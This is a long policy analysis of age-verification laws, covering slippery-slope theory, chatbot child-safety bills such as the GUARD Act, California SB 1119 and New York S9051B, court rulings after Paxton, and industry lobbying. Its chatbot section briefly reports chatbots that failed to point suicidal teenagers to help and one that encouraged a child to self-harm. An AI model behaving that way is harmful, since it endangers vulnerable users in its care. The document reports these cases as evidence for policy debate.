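Robbins had at first intended to pass the social media restrictions together with the pornography bill, according to the report, a detail that EFF leaves out. He wanted both laws from the start and split them for tactical reasons, so the pornography law did not give him the idea of regulating social media. In 2023, Alabama Daily News reported on an earlier Robbins bill to keep students off social media on school internet connections. He said that bill came from his work on pornography, and at that point he had passed neither law.

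His plan has only half worked. Alabama passed the pornography law in 2024, but LegiScan lists his 2025 social media bill as dead (*Bill Text*, 2025), along with his next attempt (*Bill Text*, 2026). His statement is good evidence of what one legislator hoped for, but little evidence of whether passing the easy bill made the hard one easier to pass.

### How one law can lead to another

Law professor Eugene Volokh set out the ways this can happen in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). He defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A, which you might like, materially increases the probability that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. A and B don't have to be similar. The risk depends on whether later legislators, judges and voters are likely to draw a sensible line between them, not on whether someone could.

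**Lower costs.** Volokh's main example is gun registration. A government that doesn't know who owns guns would have to search every home to confiscate them, which would be expensive and unpopular. With a register, it can search only the homes of owners who refuse to hand over their guns, so confiscation becomes cheaper and more voters may accept it.

Legislators can answer the objection that age checks are impractical by pointing to companies that already sell working products. New York requires large platforms to use outside age-check systems. *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January* (Vielkind, 2026) quotes an executive at one supplier, Verifymy, who describes confirming that someone is over 18 as relatively easy. But gambling sites also use age checks, so the pornography laws aren't solely responsible for the industry.

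Costs also fall when companies find new uses for data they already have. Scholars call this function creep. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as a change in a data system's proper purpose that is "imperceptibly transformative" and therefore open to dispute. Koops means that a series of small extensions can turn a system into something different while looking like more of the same, and that naming the change makes people debate it. Verifymy's email check is a fair example. It looks up an address in databases that show where someone has used it before, such as with a mortgage lender or a utility company. People gave those companies an address to manage a loan or a bill, and it now helps to decide what they can see on social media.

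Koops's definition, which describes imperceptible change, doesn't fit most of the spread of age checks very well. Legislatures in Utah and New York voted openly, after public argument.

**Changed attitudes.** People often assume that the reasons behind an existing law are probably sound. *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, from The Volokh Conspiracy, explains that they may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's commentary on New York fits this pattern. It describes age assurance as a common component of child-safety policy and focuses on how to measure and audit it, saying little about whether a state should require it. A single commentary is weak evidence of a general change in attitudes. Polls from before and after the first laws would be a better test.

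When people openly evade a law, pressure builds to close the loophole with a stricter one. Volokh uses a voting example to show how the stricter law can pass even if nobody's opinions change. His example is about marijuana, but it works equally well with three policies on age checks: none, leaky checks that a VPN can defeat, and strict checks that also restrict VPNs. Suppose any change needs 55% of the vote and voters divide as follows.

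| Share of voters | Preferences, best to worst | Vote on moving from none to leaky | Vote on moving from leaky to strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None, leaky, strict | Against | Against |
| 20% | None, strict, leaky | Against | For |
| 20% | Leaky, none, strict | For | Against |
| 10% | Leaky, strict, none | For | Against |
| 10% | Strict, none, leaky | Against | For |
| 30% | Strict, leaky, none | For | For |
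| **Total in favour** | | **60%** | **60%** |

A proposal to go straight from no checks to strict ones would get only 50% and fail. But a move from no checks to leaky ones would pass with 60%, and so would a later move from leaky checks to strict ones. The second move passes because the voters in the second row, who would rather have no checks, prefer strict checks to a widely flouted law. The voters in the third row help pass the leaky checks and end up with strict ones, the policy they like least. They can't reverse this, because a return to no checks would also get only 50%.

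David Inserra of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Gioino that regulators will keep tightening the rules when people get around them, and the sequence of events in Britain supports him. The VPN company Proton reported a 1,400% surge in sign-ups after the checks began there, and the Lords later voted for age checks on VPNs. On July 16, 2026, Ofcom also opened an investigation into TikTok, which estimates age from behaviour and may have missed many underage users. Gioino reports that Ofcom wants platforms to use "highly effective" methods, which in practice means something closer to ID or biometric checks. Inserra sits on an advisory council for TikTok, so he is not a neutral observer of that case.

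### Did the first laws cause the later ones?

Volokh wanted to include case studies of slippery slopes in law, but decided against it because it is generally very hard to tell whether a legal change was caused by an earlier one or would have happened anyway. For age checks, the obvious alternative explanation is that public worry about children led to both the laws on pornography sites and the later ones. Several facts support this explanation, at least for the spread from pornography to social media.

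The timing is one reason to doubt that pornography laws led to the wider ones. In 2023, when 35 states had legislation on minors and social media, Louisiana's checks had been running for only months, which left little time for them to change attitudes or make the technology cheaper. New York and California also fit the theory poorly, since both passed laws on social media feeds in 2024 without first passing a pornography law like Louisiana's, though they could have learned from other states.

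It is also hard to argue that pornography checks led to social media checks in Britain. The government dropped its pornography-only scheme before any site had to comply, and Parliament passed the wider act anyway. The first scheme may have helped a little, since firms had developed age-check products in anticipation of it.

The first age-check laws probably led to stricter enforcement, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that they led to checks on other services. Nobody would propose making a pornography site block VPN users unless it already had to check ages. New York's rules set a 98% threshold for detecting attempts at circumvention, which would have no purpose without the check itself.

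Supporters of the newer laws reject the idea of a slippery slope. They believe that children are also harmed on other services, and that a law limited to pornography sites therefore left most of the problem unaddressed. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, described the state's rules as "reclaiming childhood for our kids." The state's attorney general links algorithmic feeds and late-night notifications to depression, anxiety, and eating and sleep disorders. By Volokh's definition, a slippery slope is a danger only to people who oppose the outcome, and Hochul supports it.

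This is a reasonable answer to the charge of bad faith, but it means that each new law needs its own justification. Louisiana was concerned about sexual material, while New York is concerned about how a product holds a child's attention, and evidence for one concern does little to support the other. The judge who blocked Arkansas's law made a related objection. He thought the state was really worried about content on particular platforms, and that checking ages for whole platforms did not appear to be effective.

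A first law can also make later ones less likely. Volokh notes that it may energise opponents or disappoint people who had supported it. GiovanH, who strongly opposes age verification, makes a more hopeful version of this argument in *OS-Level Age Attestation is the Good One*. Under California's operating-system signal, a parent sets a child's age on the device, and adults don't have to identify themselves to anyone. GiovanH thinks this would respond to the public's worries without ID checks and relieve pressure that might otherwise produce something much worse. California's experience so far is not encouraging, since the state enacted the signal in 2025 and passed AB 1709's tougher limits for under-16s the next year. But the signal had not yet started, so it could hardly have reassured voters.

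Setbacks have often been temporary, as with the British reversal and the court rulings in Florida and Georgia. France also passed a law in 2023 requiring parental consent for under-15s to have social media accounts, but never got the European Commission's approval and barely enforced it. In July 2026 French lawmakers finalised an outright ban for the same age group. Australia had already banned under-16s from social media in December 2025. Repeated attempts like these suggest that demand for restrictions persists even when a particular law fails.

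That demand now extends to AI. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Bill Summaries and Explanatory Memos for HB 301* lists the bill as "Social Media Protections for Minors Under 16" through April 2026 and as "Social Media & AI Safety" from June. Its drafters may have seen the same danger in social media and AI, or may have found it easier to add AI to a bill already moving through the legislature.

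## Which laws require age checks for AI chatbots, and will courts uphold them?

By July 2026, twelve American states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law, according to *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse). *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that many state chatbot laws require a company to give minors extra protection only once it knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor. This resembles COPPA's old approach. California, Colorado and New York now require companies to do more to establish users' ages, and a Senate bill would require age checks for some chatbots nationwide.

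### The harm that lawmakers cite

Megan Garcia told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 about her son Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after months of conversations with a companion chatbot on Character.AI. She testified that when he confided suicidal thoughts, the chatbot never told him to get help from a person. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Cynthia Montoya of Colorado, whose daughter Juliana began using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's chatbot law, she shared a letter from a California mother who had lost a 16-year-old son.

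Lawmakers also cite OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that would be about 1.2 million people a week.

This figure shows that many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, but not that ChatGPT put them in danger. People who are already suicidal may confide in a chatbot for the same reasons they call a helpline. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,500 show these signs. If 1,500 would have been suicidal without the chatbot, it made no overall difference. If only 1,200 would have been, it added 300 cases, and if 1,700 would have been, it prevented 200. OpenAI would report 0.15% in all three situations. To tell them apart, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who don't use chatbots. The figure also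 covers users of all ages, so it doesn't give a rate for minors.

A transcript from an individual case can show that a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm, which is reason enough to require the company to fix the chatbot. But it can't show how many deaths a ban on minors would prevent, because that depends on what those children would have done without the chatbot and whether the ban would have kept them from using it. Requiring crisis referrals is therefore easier to justify than excluding minors.

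Some supporters claim more than this evidence supports. Senator Hawley's office, in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), refers to children who died or harmed themselves "at the direction of AI chatbots". That may be accurate in some cases, but a child's use of a chatbot before dying doesn't show that the chatbot directed the death.

### How the GUARD Act changed

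Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. The original bill covered AI chatbots in general, according to PolicySoup's plain-English summary, *GUARD Act*. Companies would have had to freeze existing accounts until users verified their ages, and recheck them periodically. The bill would have barred minors only from AI companions, but adults would have had to prove their age even to use a chatbot for spreadsheets. AGORA's *S3062 GUARD Act 2025*, a database entry on the same version, also says that the age-verification requirement applied to chatbots and the ban to companions.

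In April 2026 Hawley prepared a substitute, the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), which limits the account requirement and the age checks to AI companions. A company that offers one would have to do the following:

- Freeze every existing companion account until its user proves to be an adult.
- Check each new user, and recheck verified users periodically.
- Refuse access to anyone the check identifies as under 18. The bill makes no exception for parental consent.

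Under the federal bill, a company could rely on a government ID, or on a bank, device or app-store account whose age information comes from a verified ID. It could also use any other "commercially reasonable" method that can determine whether someone is an adult, which might include estimating age from a face. Asking for a birth date would not be enough. California's age signal starts from a birth date that someone types in, so it probably wouldn't satisfy the bill by itself.

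Under the substitute, companies could collect only the information they need and keep it no longer than necessary, and they could not sell or share it. They also could not hire verification firms based in, or closely tied to, certain rival countries, such as China and Russia.

Other parts of the substitute would still apply to all general chatbots. These chatbots would have to disclose at the start of every conversation that they are not human, and they could not pose as licensed professionals. A company could be fined up to $250,000 per offence for offering a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it draws minors into sexually explicit conduct or induces them to attempt suicide.

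### Did the bill really become narrower?

The duty to check ages became narrower, but its effect depends on what counts as a companion. Under the substitute, a chatbot can count as one if it simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". Someone who tells ChatGPT about a divorce is making an emotional disclosure, and a court might decide that a sympathetic reply simulates emotional interaction. If so, OpenAI would have to check ages or make ChatGPT more detached with everyone.

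The criminal provisions could also push companies to check more users than the bill expressly requires. A company that makes no effort to learn users' ages may worry that a prosecutor will call this reckless. EFF would count such provisions as an implicit mandate.

Representatives Blake Moore and Valerie Foushee introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *GUARD Act* (2026) on April 30, the day the Senate Judiciary Committee voted on Hawley's bill. The wider mandate also remains in the House bill, which requires accounts and age checks for every general chatbot. Like the Senate bill, it bans minors only from companion chatbots.

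Another clause in the House version would make the checks much more burdensome by requiring a company to put every user through every verification measure it uses. In the earlier example, a service with 1,000 users estimated everyone's age and asked only 180 people for ID. If both steps counted as verification measures, the House bill would require the service to ask all 1,000 for ID. The Senate substitute has no such requirement.

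Hawley's bill passed the committee 22 to 0, according to Medill, a news service at Northwestern University's journalism school. Medill reported that the bill would make all chatbots verify users' ages, which matches the original version of the bill but not the substitute. The vote sent the bill to the full Senate, while the House version went to two committees. In late October LaCasse was still describing states as acting in place of the federal government. If this Congress doesn't pass the bill before it ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

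The GUARD Act and Senator Husted's narrower rewrite of the CHAT Act therefore count against the claim that age-check rules only ever grow. But neither bill has become law, and EFF's claim is mainly about what happens after a government has the legal authority to check ages. The states provide better evidence on that.

### State laws

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on January 1, 2026, and did not require age checks. Operators had to disclose that the chatbot was an AI and have a protocol for users who mentioned suicide or self-harm. If they knew a user was a minor, they also had to remind the user every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.

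Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", on September 10, 2026. It requires companies to either determine every user's age or give every user the protections meant for minors. Eichen and Leong, lawyers at ZwillGen, point out that the law defines companion chatbots by what they can do. The definition covers systems capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over several conversations, so it probably includes some general-purpose chatbots.

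How the company checks a user's age depends on whether the user opens the chatbot in an app or on a website. In an app, the company will mostly rely on the age bracket from California's operating-system signal. On a website, where there may be no signal, it must meet the standard in the state's 2024 social media law. The attorney general's draft rules under that law accept facial age estimation and government ID but not a user's own statement of age. A teenager whose phone has a false adult birth date might therefore get into the app but face a stricter check on the website.

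Companies that allow minors have many other duties, most of which start on July 1, 2027. They must assess a chatbot's risks to children before releasing or substantially changing it, and they must get independent audits. They must turn off persistent memory and push notifications by default for children. If a child appears to be in imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, the company must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line.

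These duties give some support to Danny Weiss's hope that concern about children can lead to product testing, especially since Newsom had, a year earlier, vetoed the bill that Weiss's organisation backed. But a company can avoid most of the new duties by excluding minors, in which case it only has to check ages and explain publicly how it does so. Companies with few young users may prefer that to redesigning and auditing their chatbots.

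New York's law, S9051B, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It bars 12 categories of chatbot features for minors, including pretending to be human, encouraging self-harm and having lewd conversations. Companies must offer more than one method of age assurance, including at least one that doesn't rely on government ID, and must delete the age data after use. They face penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. LaCasse quotes Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, who says the categories are broad and it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

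Colorado's 2026 law is even broader, requiring age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service. Its draft rules suggest that largely the same methods will satisfy Colorado and California. This somewhat weakens Ambrose's warning that a patchwork of state laws will make compliance difficult, at least for age checks. The rules on what chatbots may do still differ considerably.

| Law or bill | Services covered | Age check | What happens to minors | Status |
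|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, Senate substitute | AI companions | Required for every user | Barred | Passed committee, April 2026 |
| GUARD Act, House version | All general chatbots | Required for every user | Barred from companions | In committee when introduced, April 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Companion chatbots | None | Reminders and limits on sexual content, if the company knows their age | In force since January 2026; SB 1119 replaces these rules for minors |
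| California SB 1119 | Companion chatbots | Required, unless everyone gets the minors' version | Safer defaults, parental controls and crisis protocols, or exclusion | Starts January 2027; most duties from July |
| New York S9051B | Companion chatbots | Required, with an option other than ID | Features in 12 categories barred | Starts January 2027 |

California's experience is stronger evidence for EFF's argument than the GUARD Act is. Within a year, the state went from no age check to an age check or reduced service for every user. SB 243 may have done little to cause this, though, because the deaths and lawsuits kept attracting attention and the new law could draw on California's existing age signal and social media rules. This looks like Volokh's lower-cost mechanism, but the laws that lowered the cost weren't chatbot laws.

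Nobody has measured the effects of New York's law or SB 1119 because neither is in force yet. SB 243 has been in force for about 11 months, but it doesn't require age checks, so evaluating it couldn't show whether checking chatbot users' ages protects children.

### Other federal proposals

Congress is also considering chatbot rules that rely more on parents. In August, the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a package that would require AI companies to offer "family accounts", which parents could use to manage a child's access to a chatbot (Birnbaum, 2026, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*). Mullin (2026), in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, criticizes another federal bill for dictating how families handle AI. A ban like the GUARD Act's leaves parents even less choice, because they can't permit access at all.

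Two more bipartisan bills appeared during the summer. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes the SAFE KIDS Act, from Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, as a federal framework on safety, privacy and parental control. According to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026), the bill from Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require safeguards for parents and forbid chatbots from encouraging self-harm or engaging in romantic interactions with children. These rules govern how a chatbot behaves, but a company may need to know which users are children to follow them.

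The House and Senate disagree about how much to require of companies. The House overwhelmingly passed a child-safety package in June, as PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports. The package omits the requirement in the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act that companies take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors.

A federal law might not replace the state laws. The GUARD Act would leave in place any state law at least as protective as its own rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to draft a national AI framework for Congress that would preempt many state AI laws, but told them not to propose overriding state protections for children. That exception makes child safety one of the areas of AI that states can regulate with less risk of federal preemption.

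### What *Paxton* decided

The main legal threat to these laws is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Companies argue that age checks burden users' speech by making them prove their age or leave. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court rejected this challenge to Texas's law on pornography sites, which is similar to Louisiana's law.

The Court reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to see material that is obscene for them, even if adults do. A state can therefore keep such material from minors, and it needs a way to tell who is a minor. The majority considered an age check an ordinary way to do this, like asking for ID in a shop. It treated the burden on adults as incidental because they could still see the material after proving their age.

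The Court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The alternative, strict scrutiny, requires a compelling aim and the least restrictive way of achieving it, so a challenger can defeat a law by identifying an effective option that restricts less speech.

The level of scrutiny a court applies could decide a case about chatbots. Under strict scrutiny, a company could point to ITIF's proposed child flag, which would protect some children without requiring adults to prove their age. The state would then have to show that the flag wouldn't work well enough, perhaps because many parents wouldn't turn it on. Under intermediate scrutiny, the state wouldn't have to prove that age checks were the least restrictive option.

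But most of what a teenager says to a chatbot, or hears from it, isn't obscene for minors, and the Supreme Court has refused to let states create new categories of speech that are off limits to children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), it struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors because violence was not in the same legal category as sexual material. *Paxton* left that decision in place. A state can fairly cite *Paxton* to defend age checks for chatbots that offer sexual role-play, but it needs a further argument to require them for chatbots that offer only friendship.

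### What courts have done since

Social media laws raise the same problem because they require age checks for services that carry mostly lawful speech. KAXE's *Supreme Court allows Mississippi social media law to go into effect* (2025) contrasts the Texas law with a Mississippi law that requires all users of common social networks to verify their age and minors to get a parent's consent. In August 2025, the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its law while the lawsuit continued. No justice dissented, but the order doesn't show that the Court approved of the law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025).

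States have done better in the lower courts during 2026. The Sixth Circuit's *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026) reversed a ruling that had blocked an Ohio law. The law requires many social networks to get a parent's consent before contracting with a child under 16, and to deny the child access without it. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok, brought the case. AP's *Court Orders Ohio Restrictions on Kids’ Use of Social Media Restored* (2026) called the ruling a blow to NetChoice, which had won in Arkansas, Louisiana and Georgia. Georgia's law has since become enforceable as well.

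The legal blog internetcases reports that the Ohio law survived strict scrutiny, which is unusual and would help states defend chatbot laws. But the three judges wrote separately, with Judge Eric Clay writing the lead opinion, Judge Alice Batchelder agreeing only with the result, and Judge Kevin Ritz dissenting. Clay and Batchelder agreed that NetChoice hadn't shown the law to be invalid as a whole. It is less clear that they agreed on why, so other courts may give the strict-scrutiny analysis less weight.

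The lead opinion also accepted incomplete evidence of harm. It acknowledged that much of the evidence about social media and children's mental health "establishes only correlation", though it said some experiments suggested causation. If other judges accept such evidence, a state could defend a chatbot law without the controlled comparisons that OpenAI's figure lacks. Masnick objects in a June 2026 Techdirt post that the opinion relied on selected horror stories and ignored research that complicates them. He adds that Techdirt had warned that *Paxton* was unlikely to stay limited to pornography. Calvert (2026) argues in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal* that a higher court should overturn the decision.

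NetChoice said in October that it would ask the Supreme Court to hear the Ohio case, according to MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026). The group has also sued over New York's SAFE for Kids Act and a children's online law in Vermont, according to Dickerson's *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws* (2026).

### The Texas app-store law

Courts have changed course most sharply over Texas's App Store Accountability Act, which requires app stores to check every user's age and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads most apps. The federal court for the Western District of Texas (2025) blocked the law in December, shortly before it was due to take effect. The judge applied strict scrutiny and found that the law probably violated the First Amendment. He compared it to a law requiring every bookstore to check every customer's age at the door, according to the law firm FKKS's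 *Texas App Store Accountability Act Enjoined*.

On June 4, 2026, the Fifth Circuit put that ruling on hold in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026). It reasoned that downloading an app is a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because the user accepts a contract and pays with personal data. Restrictions on commercial speech generally face intermediate scrutiny, and the court thought the law would probably meet that standard. It also suggested that the law might not regulate speech at all. On July 6, the Supreme Court allowed Texas to enforce the law while the lawsuits continue, in an unsigned order that gave no reasons, according to NPR's *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores* (2026).

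These rulings are provisional, and one of the three appeals judges joined the order but not its reasoning. Even so, the reasoning could help states more than *Paxton* does. A chatbot user also accepts terms of service and gives the company personal data, so a state could present an age check as a condition of that contract without arguing that the conversation itself is harmful. The weakness is that bookstores also make commercial transactions, and that doesn't let a state control which books they sell.

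In July, however, the same appeals court left in place an order blocking another Texas law's requirement to monitor and filter content that minors can see, according to *Split 5th Circuit Affirms One Injunction, Vacates Another* (Mealey's, 2026). The court found that the requirement conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. That protection may help AI companies less, since their own software produces the chatbot's replies.

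### Does the reasoning extend to chatbots?

Joel Thayer, as noted earlier, argues that it does, because chatbots are not public squares in the way that social networks are.

His argument is strongest for the parts of these laws that deal with sex. The GUARD Act's fines for sexually explicit conduct with minors are close to what *Paxton* allows, though a court would still have to decide whether all the covered material is obscene for minors. An age check on a chatbot sold for erotic role-play would also be fairly easy to defend.

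The argument is weaker for requiring age checks on every companion chatbot. Books and video games aren't public squares either, and the Supreme Court still protected video games in *Brown*. Users also have their own interest in asking questions and receiving answers, whatever the legal status of the software that writes the answers. An adult who wants to discuss an illness or a marriage may be especially reluctant to show ID first.

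States could respond that they are regulating how a product behaves rather than which ideas it expresses. New York's law, for example, restricts chatbots that pretend to be human, a pretense that might mislead a child whatever the subject of the conversation. This argument is better than relying on *Paxton* alone, but it doesn't remove the problem, because a chatbot behaves mostly by producing words. A judge deciding whether a reply was too friendly must look at its content. The broad wording that worries Gluck would make such a law more vulnerable, since companies can also challenge a law for being unclear about what it forbids.

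California's law has the advantage of not requiring an age check, since a company can give everyone the minors' version instead. But adults would then lose features such as persistent memory by default, and the Supreme Court has long been wary of laws that limit adults to reading what is fit for children. It struck down a Michigan law for this reason in *Butler v. Michigan* (1957). Giving everyone the minors' version is more defensible where adults can easily switch a feature back on.

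Procedure may matter as much as these principles. A company that asks a court to strike down a whole law on free-speech grounds must show that the law's unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. A state defending a law on companion chatbots could argue that the law has many constitutional applications to sexual conversations with minors. The company might then have to challenge only specific applications of the law, such as to a tutoring service or a chatbot for adults with depression.

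Challengers may also struggle to establish standing, the legal right to bring a claim. The lead opinion in the Ohio case held that NetChoice could not assert the rights of young users, because its members profit from keeping those users engaged. In the Texas monitoring case, the appeals court found that a student organisation lacked standing. AI companies can still argue that a law violates their own rights, but courts may not let them assert the rights of children who would lose access.

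Courts will probably uphold the rules on sexual material and many of the disclosure rules, which require companies to tell users what the product is. A general duty to check ages before any emotional conversation is much less certain to survive. In early 2025 it would have looked likely to fail, but the rulings in Ohio, Florida, Georgia and Texas have made it a close question. If the Supreme Court takes the Ohio case, its ruling on parental consent for social media will matter more for chatbot laws than *Paxton* does.

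## Why do technology companies ask for these rules?

Some of the companies these laws regulate have campaigned for them. Meta has lobbied states to require age checks in app stores, OpenAI has paid for a campaign to require them on chatbots, and in 2026 the heads of three frontier developers asked for rules on their own models. Critics such as Masnick infer that the companies want protection from rivals. Outsiders can examine the terms a company asked for and how it paid for its campaign, though they can rarely check its motives.

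### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle met a similar puzzle in the 1970s, when he reviewed proposed regulations for the US government. He expected businesses to fight costly rules, but found that some feared losing them. His 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this with the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers did because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. Regulators were also content, because the rule was easy to administer.

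*Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (Yandle, 1999) argues that lasting social regulation needs both moral campaigners and businesses that expect to profit. The campaigners give politicians a respectable reason to act, and the businesses put some of their expected profits into the political effort. The businesses care most about the details. Bootleggers wanted bars closed on Sundays, but they would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, which would have lost them customers. One of Yandle's real examples is a 1977 US law that required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even one that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did interests tied to high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because the law removed much of the advantage held by cleaner western coal.

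A rule can also favour large companies because it costs everyone the same. Suppose age checks and audits cost any chatbot company $2 million a year. A company with 50 million users pays 4 cents per user, while one with 50,000 users pays $40 per user and may have to close. But the large company is still $2 million worse off unless it gains customers. If each user brings in $10 a year, it needs 200,000 new users to break even, so four rivals with 50,000 users each would have to close and all their users switch to it. A legislature can remove most of this effect by exempting small companies.

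Regulatory capture is the shaping of rules to serve the companies they regulate. A company's endorsement of a rule is weak evidence of capture, since the company may also endorse it to improve its reputation or because it expects the rule to pass anyway. A term that helps the company but not the people the rule is meant to protect is much stronger evidence, especially if the company bargained for it. Terms that cost the company money are evidence against capture. Hidden funding suggests that a company thought its name would put people off, but it doesn't show that the rule is bad.

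### Meta and the app stores

Meta wants Apple and Google to check ages in their app stores. Insurance Journal's *Meta Clashes With Apple, Google Over Child Age Check Legislation* (2025), a republished Bloomberg report, says Meta compares an app store to a liquor store that checks its customers' ID. Apple replies that the app store is more like a mall and Meta is the liquor store.

Meta lobbied for the laws in Utah and Louisiana that make app stores responsible for age checks, and by July 2025 legislators had introduced similar Meta-backed proposals in 20 states. Its record differs on laws that make social media platforms do the checking, which at least eight states had passed since 2024. Meta still belonged to NetChoice, which opposes all age-verification laws and had ten active lawsuits over them. Some of those suits challenged laws that Meta preferred, so its position was not entirely consistent.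 But Yandle's point about details fits the campaign well, because Meta seems mainly concerned with which company has to do the checking.

Three people familiar with the funding told Bloomberg that Meta was helping to pay for the Digital Childhood Alliance, a coalition of conservative groups that leads the campaign for app-store checks. Neither Meta nor the alliance directly answered Bloomberg's questions about the funding, though Meta said it had collaborated with the alliance. Casey Stefanski, the alliance's director, said it included more than 100 organisations and child safety advocates. The U.S. House of Representatives (2025) lists polling by the alliance in its record of a December 2025 hearing, among the submissions on the App Store Accountability Act, the federal version of these laws. The entry names the alliance and its pollster but not Meta.

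Apple and Google have fought back with much the same tactics. A Google spokesperson called the bills Meta's "effort to offload their own responsibilities to keep kids safe." The App Association (ACT), a group that Apple backs, ran advertisements in four states claiming that pornography companies were behind the bills, which the adult industry's main lobby denied. By May 2026, ACT was urging senators to consider a rival bill, the Parents Over Platforms Act. The Next Web's *Meta and Google fund the kids groups they cite back at regulators* reports that Meta and Google pay child-safety groups and then cite the groups' praise as expert support.

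In Techdirt's *Meta Joins Google In Turning Its Back On The Open Web*, Masnick charges that a mandate would burden Meta's smaller competitors and that Meta wants Apple and Google to do most of the work. The second charge has better evidence. It also slightly weakens the first, because a small developer that gets ages from the app store doesn't have to buy its own age checks. But the developer would still have to handle the information correctly, and an App Association spokesperson quoted by the Tech Oversight Project said the bills would make small developers "collateral damage."

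After Meta's settlement in August 2026, a company official told reporters that legislation would have been better because it could "immediately bind all of our competitors to the same rules" (Axios, *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety*, 2026). The remark sounds self-interested, but Meta also has a legitimate problem. If teenagers who reach their two-hour limit on Instagram move to TikTok, Meta loses users and the teenagers are no better off. A rule that covers both companies would avoid this, so it could benefit Meta and the teenagers.

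### OpenAI's ballot measure in California

In 2025 OpenAI's lobbyists opposed AB 1064, a California chatbot bill co-sponsored by Common Sense Media, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. After Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in October, Common Sense proposed a ballot measure with similar rules. In December OpenAI proposed a rival measure. CalMatters reports that OpenAI's measure closely followed SB 243, which was already law, and that the measure with more votes would prevail. Critics said OpenAI was trying to block stronger protections.

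On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Common Sense Media (2026) called it the strongest youth AI safety measure in the country and said it had written the text itself. The measure required age assurance, independent audits and parental controls, and restricted advertising aimed at children. These terms went well beyond OpenAI's first proposal, but Common Sense gave up some of its own demands, including a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit conversation.

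Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026), representing eight child-safety and technology groups, wrote to California legislators in February to object. Their main complaint was about liability:

- The measure's protections depended on a definition of "severe harms" that covered significant physical injury from causes such as suicide attempts and self-harm, but left out mental distress.
- It appeared to bar class actions under any law for harm that AI caused to children.
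- Only the attorney general could enforce the measure. Penalties were $1,000 per violation, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct, and applied only to procedural violations.

A class action lets many people with similar claims sue together. If a chatbot did $2,000 of harm to each of 10,000 children, few families would find it worth suing alone, but together they would have a $20 million claim. A ban on class actions would matter less after a death, because a family's claim would be large enough to bring alone. EPIC is a privacy group that joined a later letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure. EPIC (2026) counted at least seven families that had sued OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations.

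The ban on class actions is the best evidence of capture in the proposal. It would have protected AI companies from large claims, and it is hard to see how it would have made any child safer. The low penalties weaken the defence a company might offer, that one public enforcer is more predictable than many private lawsuits. According to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*, John Bennett, who signed the letter, also complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI without its usual allies. If voters had approved the measure, changing it would have taken a two-thirds vote of the legislature.

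Other objections in the letter are weaker. Bennett and colleagues said OpenAI was probably exempt from the privacy rules because it was a nonprofit, but CalMatters reports that California and Delaware had already agreed to let the company restructure. They also objected that AI companies could use their own age-assurance systems instead of the state's age signal. That would suit OpenAI, which already had such a system, but a system that estimates age from behaviour might identify a child as a minor even if the child's phone has a false birth date.

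### A coalition with an unnamed sponsor

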